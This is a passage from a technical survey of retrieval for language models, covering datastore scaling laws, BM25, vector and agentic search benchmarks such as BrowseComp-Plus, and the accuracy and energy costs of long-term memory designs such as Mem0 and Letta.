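### A scaling law for retrieval

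A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's performance to its size and training data. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended a scaling law to include datastore size. They trained models of the OLMo-2 design at six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. Their datastores came from the same web collection and held up to 20 tokens per model parameter, capped at 20 billion tokens. In the main experiments, the datastore contained only text that was not in the model's training data. The scaffold retrieved five passages for each question in nine benchmarks.

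Their formula has two parts, performance without retrieval and the improvement from retrieval:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) × log(1 + η × R/10⁹)

P(N, D) = A × (N/10⁹)^(−α) + B × (D/10⁹)^(−β) + L₀

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | Perplexity of the correct answer, measured per character (lower is better) |
| N | Number of parameters |
| D | Number of training tokens |
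| R | Number of tokens in the datastore |
| P | Perplexity without retrieval |
| A, α | How much a small model costs in perplexity, and how fast this cost falls as N grows |
| B, β | The same for training data |
| L₀ | The perplexity that would remain with unlimited parameters and data |
| C | The overall size of the retrieval gain |
| δ | How the gain depends on model size: above zero, smaller models gain more |
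| ζ | How the gain depends on training tokens per parameter: above zero, lightly trained models gain more |
| η | How early the gain sets in as the datastore grows |

The fitted constants for Natural Questions are C = 0.01321, δ = 0.604 and ζ = 0.258, with η = 1,000,000. The table of constants doesn't include A and B, so the example below calculates only the second part of the formula, the fall in perplexity due to retrieval. It compares a model of 233 million parameters with one of 3 billion. Both have one datastore token and ten training tokens per parameter. The ratio of training tokens to parameters makes the ζ factor equal to 1.

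| | 233 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Size factor, (N/10⁹)^(−0.604) | 2.41 | 0.515 |
| Datastore factor, log(1 + 10⁶ × R/10⁹) | 12.36 | 14.91 |
| Predicted fall in perplexity | 0.01321 × 2.41 × 12.36 ≈ 0.39 | 0.01321 × 0.515 × 14.91 ≈ 0.10 |

The smaller model gains almost four times as much, although its datastore is about a thirteenth of the size. More training reduces the gain further. If the larger model were trained on 25 tokens per parameter instead of ten, the predicted fall would be 0.08 rather than 0.10.

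Singh and colleagues tested the formula on combinations of model size and training data that they had left out of the fitting. Its average error was 6.3 per cent of the perplexity, compared with 7.0 per cent for a simpler formula that gives every model the same gain from a datastore and 9.2 per cent for one with no retrieval term. Letting the gain vary with size and training slightly improved the predictions on all nine benchmarks. When the researchers left out the 3-billion-parameter models and predicted them from the smaller ones, the error was 5.3 per cent, which is encouraging for modest extrapolation to larger models.

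The estimate of the constant η is less reliable. It reached the highest value the researchers allowed, so the data do not show where the gain begins. Taken literally, the formula would give the 233-million-parameter model more than half of its gain from a datastore of just one million tokens, so it is unsuitable for datastores that small.

A fairly small datastore provided most of the benefit. At one datastore token per parameter, the median gain was 91 per cent of the largest gain observed.

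Much of the gain from retrieval came from text that the models had already seen. For models from 728 million to 3 billion parameters, a datastore made of the model's own training text gave 72 to 92 per cent of the gain from a datastore of unseen text. Training on a text once is evidently not enough for a model to recall it when asked about it. The extra benefit of unseen text was largest for lightly trained models and in most cases approached zero as training increased.

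Which models gain most from retrieval depends on the measure. Retrieval lowered the perplexity of the correct answer more for smaller and less trained models on seven of the nine benchmarks, but it raised accuracy more for larger and more heavily trained models on all six multiple-choice benchmarks that allowed a stable fit.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1 per cent and a wrong one 3 per cent. A retrieved passage on the right topic raises these to 4 and 6 per cent. The right answer is now four times as likely, but the model still picks the wrong one. A larger model starts with 30 per cent for the right answer and 35 per cent for the wrong one, and the same passage moves them to 40 and 20 per cent. The probability of the right answer has risen by only a third, but the model now answers correctly. Users usually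 care about accuracy, so the perplexity results alone would wrongly suggest that retrieval matters less for better models.

Natural Questions, the benchmark in the worked example, shows that lower perplexity may not bring more correct answers. The perplexity of the right answers fell, but the share of questions that the models answered exactly right hardly changed, and the researchers could not fit a formula for accuracy. Retrieval did correct some individual answers. For example, one model had dated the last time anyone was on the moon to "200 years ago", and after retrieval it answered 1972. By contrast, Shao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gained eight points from retrieval on the same benchmark.

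The set-up was also basic, with a fixed retriever supplying long passages that could fill the context window and no second model to re-rank them. The embedding model had 8 billion parameters, more than any of the models it served. Embedding the largest datastore for the 30-million-parameter model therefore took almost 12 times as much computation as training that model. For the 3-billion-parameter model, embedding took about a quarter as much computation as training. The finding that datastores require less computation than training therefore depends on using a small embedding model.

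### Why one gain levelled off and the other did not

Two findings about datastore size conflict less than they seem to. Singh and colleagues found that a datastore gave nearly all of its gain once it held one token per model parameter, while Shao and colleagues found that the gain had not levelled off at 1.4 trillion tokens.

The two studies cover very different ranges of datastore size relative to model size. Singh and colleagues tested at most 20 datastore tokens per parameter, and their 91 per cent is a share of the largest gain within that range. Shao and colleagues' datastore, MassiveDS, holds about 200 tokens per parameter for Llama-2 7B. One token per parameter for that model would be 7 billion tokens, which is at the very beginning of their curves.

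Singh and colleagues' formula also sets no upper limit on the gain, because its datastore term is a logarithm and each doubling of the datastore adds the same small amount. For the 233-million-parameter model in the example, going from one datastore token per parameter to 20 would add about 24 per cent to the gain. Plotted against the number of tokens, this curve appears to flatten almost at once, but it is a rising straight line on a logarithmic axis, which Shao and colleagues use for their own results.

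The datastore's contents probably matter as well. Often only a few documents answer a trivia question, and a larger collection is more likely to include one of them. Shao and colleagues made their smaller datastores by sampling at random from the whole mixture, so a datastore a tenth of the size contained only about a tenth of Wikipedia. Wikipedia alone gave Llama-2 7B the entire gain on Natural Questions and about two thirds of the gain on TriviaQA. Part of the steady improvement may therefore have come from including more of Wikipedia, and a small, well-chosen datastore could have produced much of it. Singh and colleagues drew only on general web text, so extra tokens may just have added similar text. They also used much smaller models, which would have had trouble using a rare fact even when the search found it.

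Nobody has given Singh and colleagues' models the full MassiveDS and measured both perplexity and accuracy. That experiment would settle how much each difference contributes.

### Retrieving what the model has already read

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, asked how much models fail to learn from their training text. They trained five models, the largest with 77.8 billion parameters, and let each one search the collections it had trained on. A small embedding model found the 100 best passages for each question, and a second small model re-ranked them. To calculate the compute-equivalent gain, which they call a compute multiplier, they fitted a curve to the MMLU scores without retrieval and read off the training compute needed to match each score with retrieval.

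| Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU without retrieval (%) | MMLU with retrieval (%) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 147 billion | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.28 |
| 12.6 billion | 252 billion | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.17 |
| 23.3 billion | 503 billion | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.74 |
| 36.8 billion | 786 billion | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.23 |
| 77.8 billion | 1,573 billion | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.88 |

The multiplier averages 4.86, close to the fivefold gain used as an illustration earlier. It first rises, perhaps because a better model uses what it reads more effectively, and then falls as models learn more of the text themselves. The last figure is the least certain because it is an extrapolation. Matching that score without retrieval would take more compute than any of the five models received.

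If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an illustrative rate, a multiplier of 7.17 equals about ten months of progress and a multiplier of 2.88 equals about five and a half months. In this experiment, retrieval has a level effect that shrinks as models grow, as we would expect from absorption.

Fang and colleagues found that 14 per cent of the MMLU questions appeared somewhere in the training collections, but removing documents that overlapped with the questions made little difference to the gain. The multiplier was higher in science and mathematics (6.2 on average) than in the humanities (2.5), so the datastore did more than supply obscure facts. A page that works through a similar physics problem may help a model to reason.

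Building the datastore takes little compute at this scale and is done only once. Assuming two operations per parameter per token, embedding the roughly 1.2 trillion tokens takes about a quarter of the compute used to train the smallest model and 0.2 per cent of that used to train the largest. The multiplier doesn't include the extra work of answering each question.

The method also seems to have plenty of room for improvement. With the public model Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval and re-ranking raised the MMLU score from 71.6 to 77.7 per cent, an estimated multiplier of 3.56. Adding majority voting, with a varied set of passages for each answer, raised it to 82.1 per cent, a multiplier of about 11. Preparing the documents more carefully also helped. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the same model scored 59.1 per cent with a ready-made copy of Wikipedia from June 2025. The score rose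 to 69.0 per cent with a copy from the same month that Fang and colleagues extracted themselves, keeping more of the tables and information boxes.

### From these models to the frontier

Extending the curves to today's largest models gives conflicting predictions. Between Fang and colleagues' second and fifth models, the multiplier fell by a factor of about 1.8 for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate it would reach 1, meaning no gain, at about 70 times the compute of their largest model. Singh and colleagues' perplexity formula also implies that the gain fades away. Their accuracy formula implies that the gain grows without limit as models get bigger, which is impossible because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. RETRO's gain stayed constant over the range its developers tested. With so few data points and such different measures, none of these curves is very reliable far outside the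 range of its own data.

The shrinking gains were also measured with datastores of public text and questions mostly about public facts, which a large enough model can memorise. Singh and colleagues' "unseen" text was new to the model, but it came from the same web collection as the training text and often covered the same facts. These experiments therefore give no reason to expect retrieval to become less useful for new or private information, such as a shop's next returns policy.

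Frontier products also use retrieval differently from these experiments, in which most models had been trained only to predict text and received one set of passages per question. A current agent can search again if the first results don't answer the question. Better search would probably increase the gains from retrieval. Training models to reason might increase them further or make some of the passages unnecessary, and only tests on models trained this way can show which.

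The experiments provide more evidence about predictability. When researchers keep the retriever and the source of the documents fixed, performance changes smoothly with model size and datastore size, and they can predict the performance of a somewhat larger model from smaller ones. This is evidence against sudden jumps from simply adding more text, but it doesn't rule out jumps from better engineering. The more carefully prepared copy of Wikipedia raised a score by ten points without any change to the model, and the scaling law has no term that would have predicted this gain.

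## Tests of retrieval when the model answers

When an agent can search repeatedly, its success depends on both the retriever (the software that ranks documents) and the model that writes the queries. Experiments that change one and keep the other fixed can show how much each contributes.

### The main designs and what they cost

| Design | Work before any question | Work for each question |
|---|---|---|
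| BM25 (keyword search) | Index the words in every document | A quick look-up |
| Vector search | Run an embedding model over every passage | Embed the question and find its neighbours |
| Reranking | Nothing beyond the first search | Run a second model over the best candidates |
| Graph index | Run a language model over every document to extract facts and links | Follow the links |
| Whole collection in the context window | Nothing | Process the whole collection |
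| Agentic search | Whatever the search tool needs | Run the model several times on a growing text |

BM25 is an old formula for keyword search that is still in wide use. It scores a document d for each word t in the query q and adds up the scores:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avg))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length and avg is the average length in the collection. IDF(t) is higher for rarer words. The formula also has two settings that matter a great deal. The setting b controls how strongly it penalizes long documents, and k₁ controls how much repetition counts. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count 1.7 times as much as one occurrence if k₁ is 0.9, and 7.4 times as much if k₁ is 25.

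A reranker reads the question together with each candidate passage instead of comparing their embeddings. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on six collections, scoring from 0 to 100 how high each one ranked the relevant documents. The reranker ReasonRank averaged 47.0 and BM25 averaged 20.3. On one collection, however, ReasonRank scored 28.7 while a plain vector search scored 62.7, so a reranker can also make the order worse.

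Graph indexes are meant for questions whose evidence lies in several documents. In GraphRAG, a language model extracts people, places and other entities from every document, along with the relations between them, and writes summaries of groups of related entities. HippoRAG builds a similar graph and searches outward from the entities in the question to their neighbours. Both need a language model to process the whole collection in advance and new documents as they arrive.

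A graph is not always worth that work. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) compares coding agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. It reports that an agent guided by a graph of the program scored 23.7 percentage points lower than one that mainly used grep, a command that finds lines matching a given pattern. That graph came from the structure of the code, so the result is weak evidence about GraphRAG or HippoRAG, which work on ordinary text.

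In agentic search, the model directs the searches. In a different paper called *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) gave a model a vector search tool and let it search any number of times before submitting a ranked list of documents. With the same embedding model, the agent's ranking beat a single search by 4.9 points on business documents and by 12.5 points on questions that require reasoning. But the agent took 107 seconds per question instead of 0.67, and processed about 764,000 input tokens.

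### Training a model to search

A model can learn to search by reinforcement learning. Search-R1, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model, is a well-known example. Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, used a newer form of the method to train models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model had to find the files in a program that a programmer would need to change to fix a bug. The training works as follows:

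1. The researchers collect past bug fixes. The files that the programmer changed are the right answer.
2. A larger model demonstrates some searches, and the small model learns to imitate them. Steps that find a new correct file count most in this training, and steps that end in an error count for very little.
3. The small model then attempts each of about 11,000 further bugs on its own, 16 times per bug. In each attempt it writes queries, reads the results and submits a list of files.
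4. Software scores the list with F1, which is 1 for a perfect list and falls with every missing or wrong file. It subtracts 0.5 if the model never searched or never submitted a list.
5. The software subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts from each score. It then adjusts the weights to make the model's output in above-average attempts more likely and its output in below-average attempts less likely.

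Suppose a bug has two correct files and, for simplicity, the model makes only four attempts to find them. The first submits both files and one wrong one (F1 of 0.80), the second submits one correct file (0.67), the third submits only wrong files (0), and the fourth finds nothing and never submits (−0.5). The average is 0.24, so training encourages the first two attempts, by 0.56 and 0.43, and discourages the others. The model learns which queries were good only from these final scores.

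After training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 67.3 per cent on SWE-bench Lite with about two searches per bug. Qwen3-32B, which is about 19 times as large but did not have this training, scored 63.5 per cent with the same tool. Lasbordes and colleagues also searched once with the original bug report and kept only the correct files from the top ten results. Even with this perfect selection, the single search scored 59.7 per cent, so the trained model's own queries found files that it had missed.

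The benefit has been small on much harder questions. *CAFE* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered 4.4 per cent of BrowseComp-Plus benchmark questions before training. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning raised this to 6.8 per cent, and the paper's own training method reached 7.7 per cent.

### BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find on the web. Agents normally use live web search to answer them, so nobody can tell whether a better score comes from the model or from the search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces live search with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents for 830 of the questions. For each question, the collection includes about six documents with verified evidence and many others that look relevant but do not help. Every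 model used a tool that returned the first 512 tokens of each of the five best matches.

| Model | Correct with BM25 (%) | Correct with vector search (%) | Searches per question, vector search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Search-R1 32B | 3.9 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
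| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 |

Replacing BM25 with vector search, using the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, raised scores by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5 and 21 for GPT-4.1. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised them by 35 points with vector search and 41 with BM25, so in this experiment the choice of answering model mattered more than the search method. Search-R1 did no better than Qwen3-32B, and both rarely searched more than once or twice.

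Searching with GPT-5's own queries instead of the full question raised recall, the share of the evidence documents that a search finds. The gain was larger for BM25, the weaker retriever, than for vector search. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as the query, BM25's top 100 results contained 4.7 per cent of the evidence documents. GPT-5 saw at most about 116 results over its 23 BM25 searches, and they contained 61.7 per cent. With vector search, recall was 47.7 per cent for the full question and 79.0 per cent for GPT-5's queries.

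*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) showed that these BM25 scores were too low. BM25's usual settings suit short texts, but the documents in this collection average over 5,000 words, so Hsu and colleagues raised k₁ from 0.9 to 25 and b from 0.4 to 1. They also let the agent page through up to 1,000 results and open any of them. GPT-5 then answered 74.6 per cent of the questions correctly with BM25. When Hsu and colleagues regraded Chen and colleagues' runs with their own grading model, GPT-5 scored 58.3 per cent with BM25 and 73.0 per cent with vector search.

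Much of the improvement came from the two settings, which raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64 to 82 per cent on a sample of 100 questions. Hsu and colleagues chose the settings using questions from the benchmark, which may have inflated the result slightly. They also did not test vector search in their new scaffold, which might have improved it too. Their experiment shows that earlier tests had underrated BM25, but not whether BM25 is as good as vector search.

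Nine models using this same BM25 set-up scored between 54.8 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 83.1 per cent (GPT-5.5). Haiku's search results contained 94.1 per cent of the evidence, almost as much as GPT-5.5's, but Haiku was much worse at picking out and using that evidence.

### Text search or vector search for coding agents

Some coding products, such as Cursor, search an index of embeddings, while others, such as Claude Code, explore the files with commands like grep. Tests comparing the two approaches have produced conflicting results, partly because few of them change only the search tool.

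Lasbordes and colleagues came close to doing so. They trained one set of small models with grep and another with both grep and colgrep, a semantic search tool that one of them had developed, but otherwise trained them the same way. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found 26.1 per cent of the correct files with grep and 56.5 per cent with colgrep. Training nearly closed this gap, raising the figures to 70.6 and 72.7 per cent. The grep model was much better at naming the exact function to change, although the reward for both models covered only files.

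*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared vector search with grep on questions about how a program works. The system using vector search answered 65.2 per cent correctly, compared with 46.2 per cent for the one using grep, and cost less than half as much per correct answer. But the two systems differed in more than the search tool, because in the grep system a main agent handed the searching to a second agent, which returned only a condensed result. This hand-off accounted for 41.8 per cent of the grep system's failures, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of grep from the effect of splitting up the work.

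Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared grep with vector search in four scaffolds, using 116 questions about long chat histories instead of code. Grep was more accurate with every model and scaffold when the results went straight into the context window. When the scaffold saved the results to a file for the agent to open, vector search was more accurate in five of ten cases. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold and GPT-5.4, saving the results to a file cut grep's accuracy from 93.1 to 55.2 per cent. The way results reach the model can evidently affect accuracy more than the choice of search method does.

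Grep also has trouble with large collections because it doesn't rank its matches. Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 terminal commands in place of vector search, and its score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 69.0 to 80.0 per cent, though the scaffold changed too. They then added unrelated web pages to the collection and tested 100 of the questions. Doubling the collection to 200,000 documents lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, and at 400,000 documents it fell to 37.5 per cent. *CORE* (2026) describes a version of the benchmark with 553 million documents, where using grep to search every file would hardly be practical. A single project's code is usually small enough for grep, which may be why the method works so well there.

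### Retrieval or a long context window

BrowseComp-Plus is too big for a system to avoid retrieval by putting the whole collection into the context window. Its documents total about 520 million words, roughly 700 times what a window of one million tokens can hold.

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on the benchmark without a search tool, giving it all the verified evidence for each question, about 32,000 words on average. It answered 93.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4 per cent when it had to find the evidence by vector search. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 10.4 to 83.3 per cent, even though the evidence for 50 of the questions did not fit into its context window. These models therefore had much less trouble reading several long documents than finding them.

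The choice between agentic search and a long context window is hard when a collection just fits in the window, as a company's handbook might. Agentic search isn't obviously cheaper in that case. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues counted 764,000 input tokens per question, enough to read about 570,000 words once. However, much of an agent's input is earlier text that the scaffold resends at every step, and providers charge less for repeated text. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, 82 to 90 per cent of the tokens qualified for the lower price. A similar discount could apply to a handbook kept in a long context window if many users asked about it.

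Long searches also fill the context window with old results, which the scaffold can keep or remove. Li and colleagues tested five policies for handling them, using GPT-5.4 nano on 100 questions. The model answered 72 per cent correctly when the scaffold kept everything, and between 69 and 77 per cent with the four policies that shortened the history. With so few questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

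### How retrieval fails

To find out where a search went wrong, researchers check whether the right documents appeared in the results and whether the agent then used them. Li and colleagues did this for the 176 questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly with terminal commands but not with vector search. In 34 cases the vector search had found none of the documents containing the answer, in 83 it had found some of them, and in 59 it had found all of them.

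The retrieval tool, as well as the model, may have contributed to the 59 failures. Chen and colleagues' standard tool shows only the beginning of each document, and for 13.5 per cent of the questions the answer comes later in the document. When they let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4 to 43.6 per cent.

The 83 partial cases show how hard it is to gather evidence spread over several documents. An agent may need one page to learn a name before it can search for a second page about that name, so if it misses the first page, it can't write the next query. But an agent doesn't always need to find every document. On 100 questions, GPT-5.4 nano with terminal commands found only 28 per cent of the documents containing the answer but answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly. With vector search, it found 57 per cent of the documents and answered 45 per cent of the questions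 correctly. Terminal commands let it search inside a document for the exact lines it needed.

Retrieved text can also mislead a model, or the model may ignore the text and rely on what it learned in training. Barak Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, tested both problems by asking four models 3,000 questions under four conditions:

- the question alone
- the question with a passage containing the answer
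- the same passage surrounded by unrelated text
- the passage with an invented name in place of the answer

The unrelated text barely lowered accuracy. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 95.9 per cent right with the plain passage and 95.5 per cent with the padding. Text that nearly fits the question is probably more harmful. Hsu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes settled on a plausible but wrong candidate and kept searching for more about it, while GPT-5.5 tended to go back to the original clues.

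With the invented names, Or tested for what he calls prior dominance, where a model relies on its training more than on the passage. He counted how often the model still favoured the original answer.

| Model | Kept the original answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.1 |

The evidence for Or's conclusion that larger models are more likely to keep their original answers is thin. All four models are old, only one is commercial, and the 7-billion-parameter model kept its original answers slightly less often than the smallest. He also counted a model as having kept its original answer if it gave that answer an average probability of just 5 per cent per token, even though it could be far more likely to give the invented name.

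The models may also have been right to resist. Each passage contained a made-up name, and it is sensible for a model to reject a forged fact about a famous person. The same resistance would be harmful if a shop had changed its returns policy and the model kept quoting the old one. A better test would use facts that changed after training, and would check separately whether models resist false passages.

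### How much depends on the retriever

On BrowseComp-Plus, most of the difference between good and bad systems now seems to come from the model that directs the search. With the same scaffold and BM25 settings, scores differed by up to 28 points between models. Strong models can make up for a mediocre retriever by trying different queries. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that letting a model direct the search reduced the gap between a strong and a weak embedding model by 57 per cent on average. But strong models do not fully make up for a badly configured retriever. Even GPT-5.4's score differed by 18 points depending on BM25's two settings.

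*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on the same questions. Differences in how much evidence they found accounted for 56 to 60 per cent of each stronger agent's lead over gpt-oss-120b. An agent that writes better queries also finds more evidence, so these figures don't measure the retriever's contribution.

Better retrievers still help, especially those built for agents. *AgentIR* (2026) presents a retriever that uses the agent's reasoning as well as its query. An agent looking for a song made in the back room of a studio might search for "backroom studio", which a retriever given only the query could mistake for the name of a company. With Tongyi-DR, a model built for this kind of research, AgentIR raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus to 66.3 per cent, 17.6 points higher than with the embedding model it started from. *ITER*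 (2026) changed only the retriever for six different agents and found an average relative improvement of 15.4 per cent over an earlier retriever, so the benefit was not limited to one agent.

Better retrieval can add less to the scores of the strongest models. GPT-5.5 got 83.1 per cent with BM25, and the much older GPT-4.1 got 93.5 per cent when it had all the evidence, so perfect retrieval might add ten points or somewhat more. Ranking would be a good place to start, because BM25 placed 94.7 per cent of the evidence somewhere in GPT-5.5's results, but GPT-5.5 looked at excerpts from only 73.6 per cent. Hsu and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the agent, which rarely looks far down the list. A reranker that moved the evidence to the top would also solve this problem.

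Better retrieval has more room to improve results when the model is small, the collection is huge or the answer has to come in a second rather than two minutes. But Singh and colleagues found that retrieval raises accuracy more in larger models, so weak models may still fail to use what a better retriever finds.

These results partly support the absorption argument, because models have taken over much of the work of writing and revising queries. They also show a clear elicitation gap, since testing GPT-5.4 with BM25's usual settings would have underestimated it by 18 points.

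## Tests of long-term memory designs

A memory system writes its own collection, unlike the systems in the search tests, which searched collections that other people had written. Its designers therefore also have to decide how much work the system does when information arrives and how much it leaves until someone asks for that information. The competing designs differ mainly in this choice.

### One change of address in seven designs

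In the shopping example, a customer mentions during a long chat in March that she has moved from 8 Station Road to 12 Mill Lane. In June, she orders printer ink.

The simplest design, a flat store, saves the March chat unchanged and indexes it for keyword or vector search, without running a language model. In June, a search for "delivery address" returns passages about both addresses, and the model has to work out from the dates which is current.

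Mem0, a product its developers described in *Mem0* (2025), runs a language model over the chat to extract short facts such as "lives at 12 Mill Lane". It then looks up similar facts in the store, and the model decides whether to add the new fact, update an old one or delete one. Reading from the store later takes little compute, because it needs only a single vector search and no language model. But anything the model did not extract from the chat is lost.

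*MemGPT* (2023) describes a system, now called Letta, that borrows from operating systems, which move data between a small, fast memory and a large, slow disk. The context window serves as the fast memory. The model keeps a short block of core facts there and calls tools to move other text out to storage or bring it back. Suppose a user mentions a new address in March and places an order in June. If the model adds the address to the core block in March, it is already in the window when the order arrives. If it doesn't, the March chat moves to storage once the window fills up, and the model has to start a search itself to find the address.

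A-MEM writes a note about the move, adds keywords and tags, and links it to related notes. The language model may also revise neighbouring notes, for example by marking the one about Station Road as out of date. A search in June finds one of these notes and follows its links to the others.

Zep stores a graph in which a "lives at" relation connects the customer to each address. In March, Zep gives the Station Road relation an end date and the Mill Lane relation a start date, and it keeps both. It searches by keyword, by embedding and by following relations in the graph, then re-ranks the results.

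An agent that stores its memory in plain files can update a customer's address by opening a file such as customer.txt, replacing the address line and saving the file, using the same commands that a coding agent uses to edit a program. Later, it reads the file or searches it with grep to find the address. A person can also read and correct the file, but its organisation depends entirely on the model.

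In the last design, the model learns to manage its own memory. Du describes Agentic Memory, a system that gives the model tools to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard information, and uses reinforcement learning to improve its choices. In a training exercise, a model that kept Mill Lane and discarded the complaints about the removal firm would get the ink order right and earn a reward. The trained models discovered tactics such as summarising before the context window is full. Researchers are still proposing such systems, including *Memex(RL)* (March 2026) and *Uni-Mem* (October 2026). One risk is that a model learns to discard information that its training exercises never required.

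### LoCoMo, LongMemEval and MemoryArena

Most published scores come from two benchmarks released in 2024. One, LoCoMo, consists of ten long conversations between pairs of invented people. Language models wrote the conversations from character descriptions and timelines of life events, and human editors corrected the inconsistencies. The conversations average about 600 turns, or 16,000 tokens, according to *LYCHEEMEMORY V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, but researchers usually drop the 446 that the conversations don't answer. The other 1,540 ask for single facts, combinations of facts, dates, or answers that also need general knowledge.

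LongMemEval has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. Each chat history mixes the sessions that contain the answer with many unrelated ones, and averages about 115,000 tokens in the usual version, LongMemEval-S. Some questions concern facts that changed, such as the user's address. Others cover preferences, dates or things the assistant said, and some require combining evidence from several sessions.

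Both benchmarks mainly test recall. An assistant could correctly answer "Am I allergic to nuts?" and still suggest an almond cake when asked for a recipe.

*MemoryArena* (2026) tests whether agents use what they remember to decide what to do. It has 4,850 subtasks, arranged in chains so that later sessions depend on earlier ones. As *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) explains, an agent planning a trip has to keep track of preferences and constraints, and an agent shopping for a set of products has to choose items that fit together. Other chains involve web research and formal reasoning, including mathematics.

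In *Harness the Memory* (2026), agents running on the small model Qwen3-8B scored between 2.6 and 4.0 per cent on 270 travel-planning tasks, even with partial credit, whichever memory design they used. The tasks are too hard to be useful for ranking memory designs on a model this small.

Du cites a much better result from the same benchmark, over 80 per cent with an active memory and about 45 per cent with only a long context window. He uses this result, among others, to argue that memory often matters more than the choice of model. But the summary in *MemoryArena* reports low success rates for the best memory methods, which is hard to reconcile with Du's figures, so they provide little support for his claim.

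### What it costs to write a memory

*Agent Memory* compares ten systems on the same hardware with the same models. Its main test used 300 questions and five LongMemEval histories of about 360,000 tokens each. Qwen3-32B answered the questions and built the memories for the designs that use a language model to write them. The table leaves out the tenth system, which keeps the whole history in the context window.

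| System | What it stores | Correct (%) | Total time | Energy per correct answer (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Original text, keyword index | 47.0 | 16 minutes | 4.1 |
| GraphRAG | Graph | 46.0 | 1.8 hours | 15.1 |
| HippoRAG v2 | Graph | 44.3 | 44 minutes | 10.1 |
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 42.7 | 11.8 hours | 116.1 |
| Vector search | Original text, embeddings | 39.8 | 14 minutes | 4.1 |
| SimpleMem | Condensed entries | 36.0 | 3.9 hours | 50.7 |
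| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 32.0 | 4.0 hours | 50.8 |
| Letta | Core block and archive | 27.7 | 14.4 hours | 185.9 |
| MIRIX | Separate stores for different types of memory | 20.0 | 6.0 hours | 144.6 |

Keyword search over the original text (BM25) ranked first and used about 1/45 as much energy per correct answer as Letta. Most of the difference came from building the memory. For one history, this took 32 joules with BM25 and about 1.05 million joules with Mem0, which is nine times the energy BM25 needed to index the history and answer all 60 of its questions.

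Doing more processing when memories are stored can make retrieval faster. Mem0 took about 0.1 seconds to prepare to answer, whereas SimpleMem, which plans and repeats its searches, took 22.6 seconds. GPT-4.1-mini took about 38 seconds per answer when it read the whole history for every question.

But slow writes can also leave a memory out of date. In a simulation with a new session every five seconds, Mem0, Letta, A-MEM and two other systems fell behind and answered from stores that lacked at least the latest session. If a customer gave her new address and immediately ordered ink, the parcel might go to her old address. The alternative is to make her wait for the write to finish, which takes around ten seconds with Mem0 and can take over 100 seconds with the slower systems. For Letta, A-MEM and MIRIX, each new message also requires more processing as the store grows, because the model has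 more old records to check.

BM25 also came first on a wider set of tasks with GPT-4o-mini, scoring 55.8 per cent to Mem0's 26.8. But exact word matches help on many of those tasks, and BM25's lead over the more structured systems shrinks or disappears on the harder ones. The comparison may be particularly unfair to Letta, because its design relies heavily on the model's judgement and should benefit from a better model. The researchers also had to limit Letta's tool calls, because the local models would otherwise have repeated the same call hundreds of times.

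Designs also differ in how good a model they need to write to memory. GraphRAG's accuracy stayed at 47 to 48 per cent whether GPT-4o-mini or the tiny Qwen3-1.7B built the graph. MIRIX failed completely with Qwen3-1.7B, which could not reliably produce tool calls in the required format.

### Facts that change

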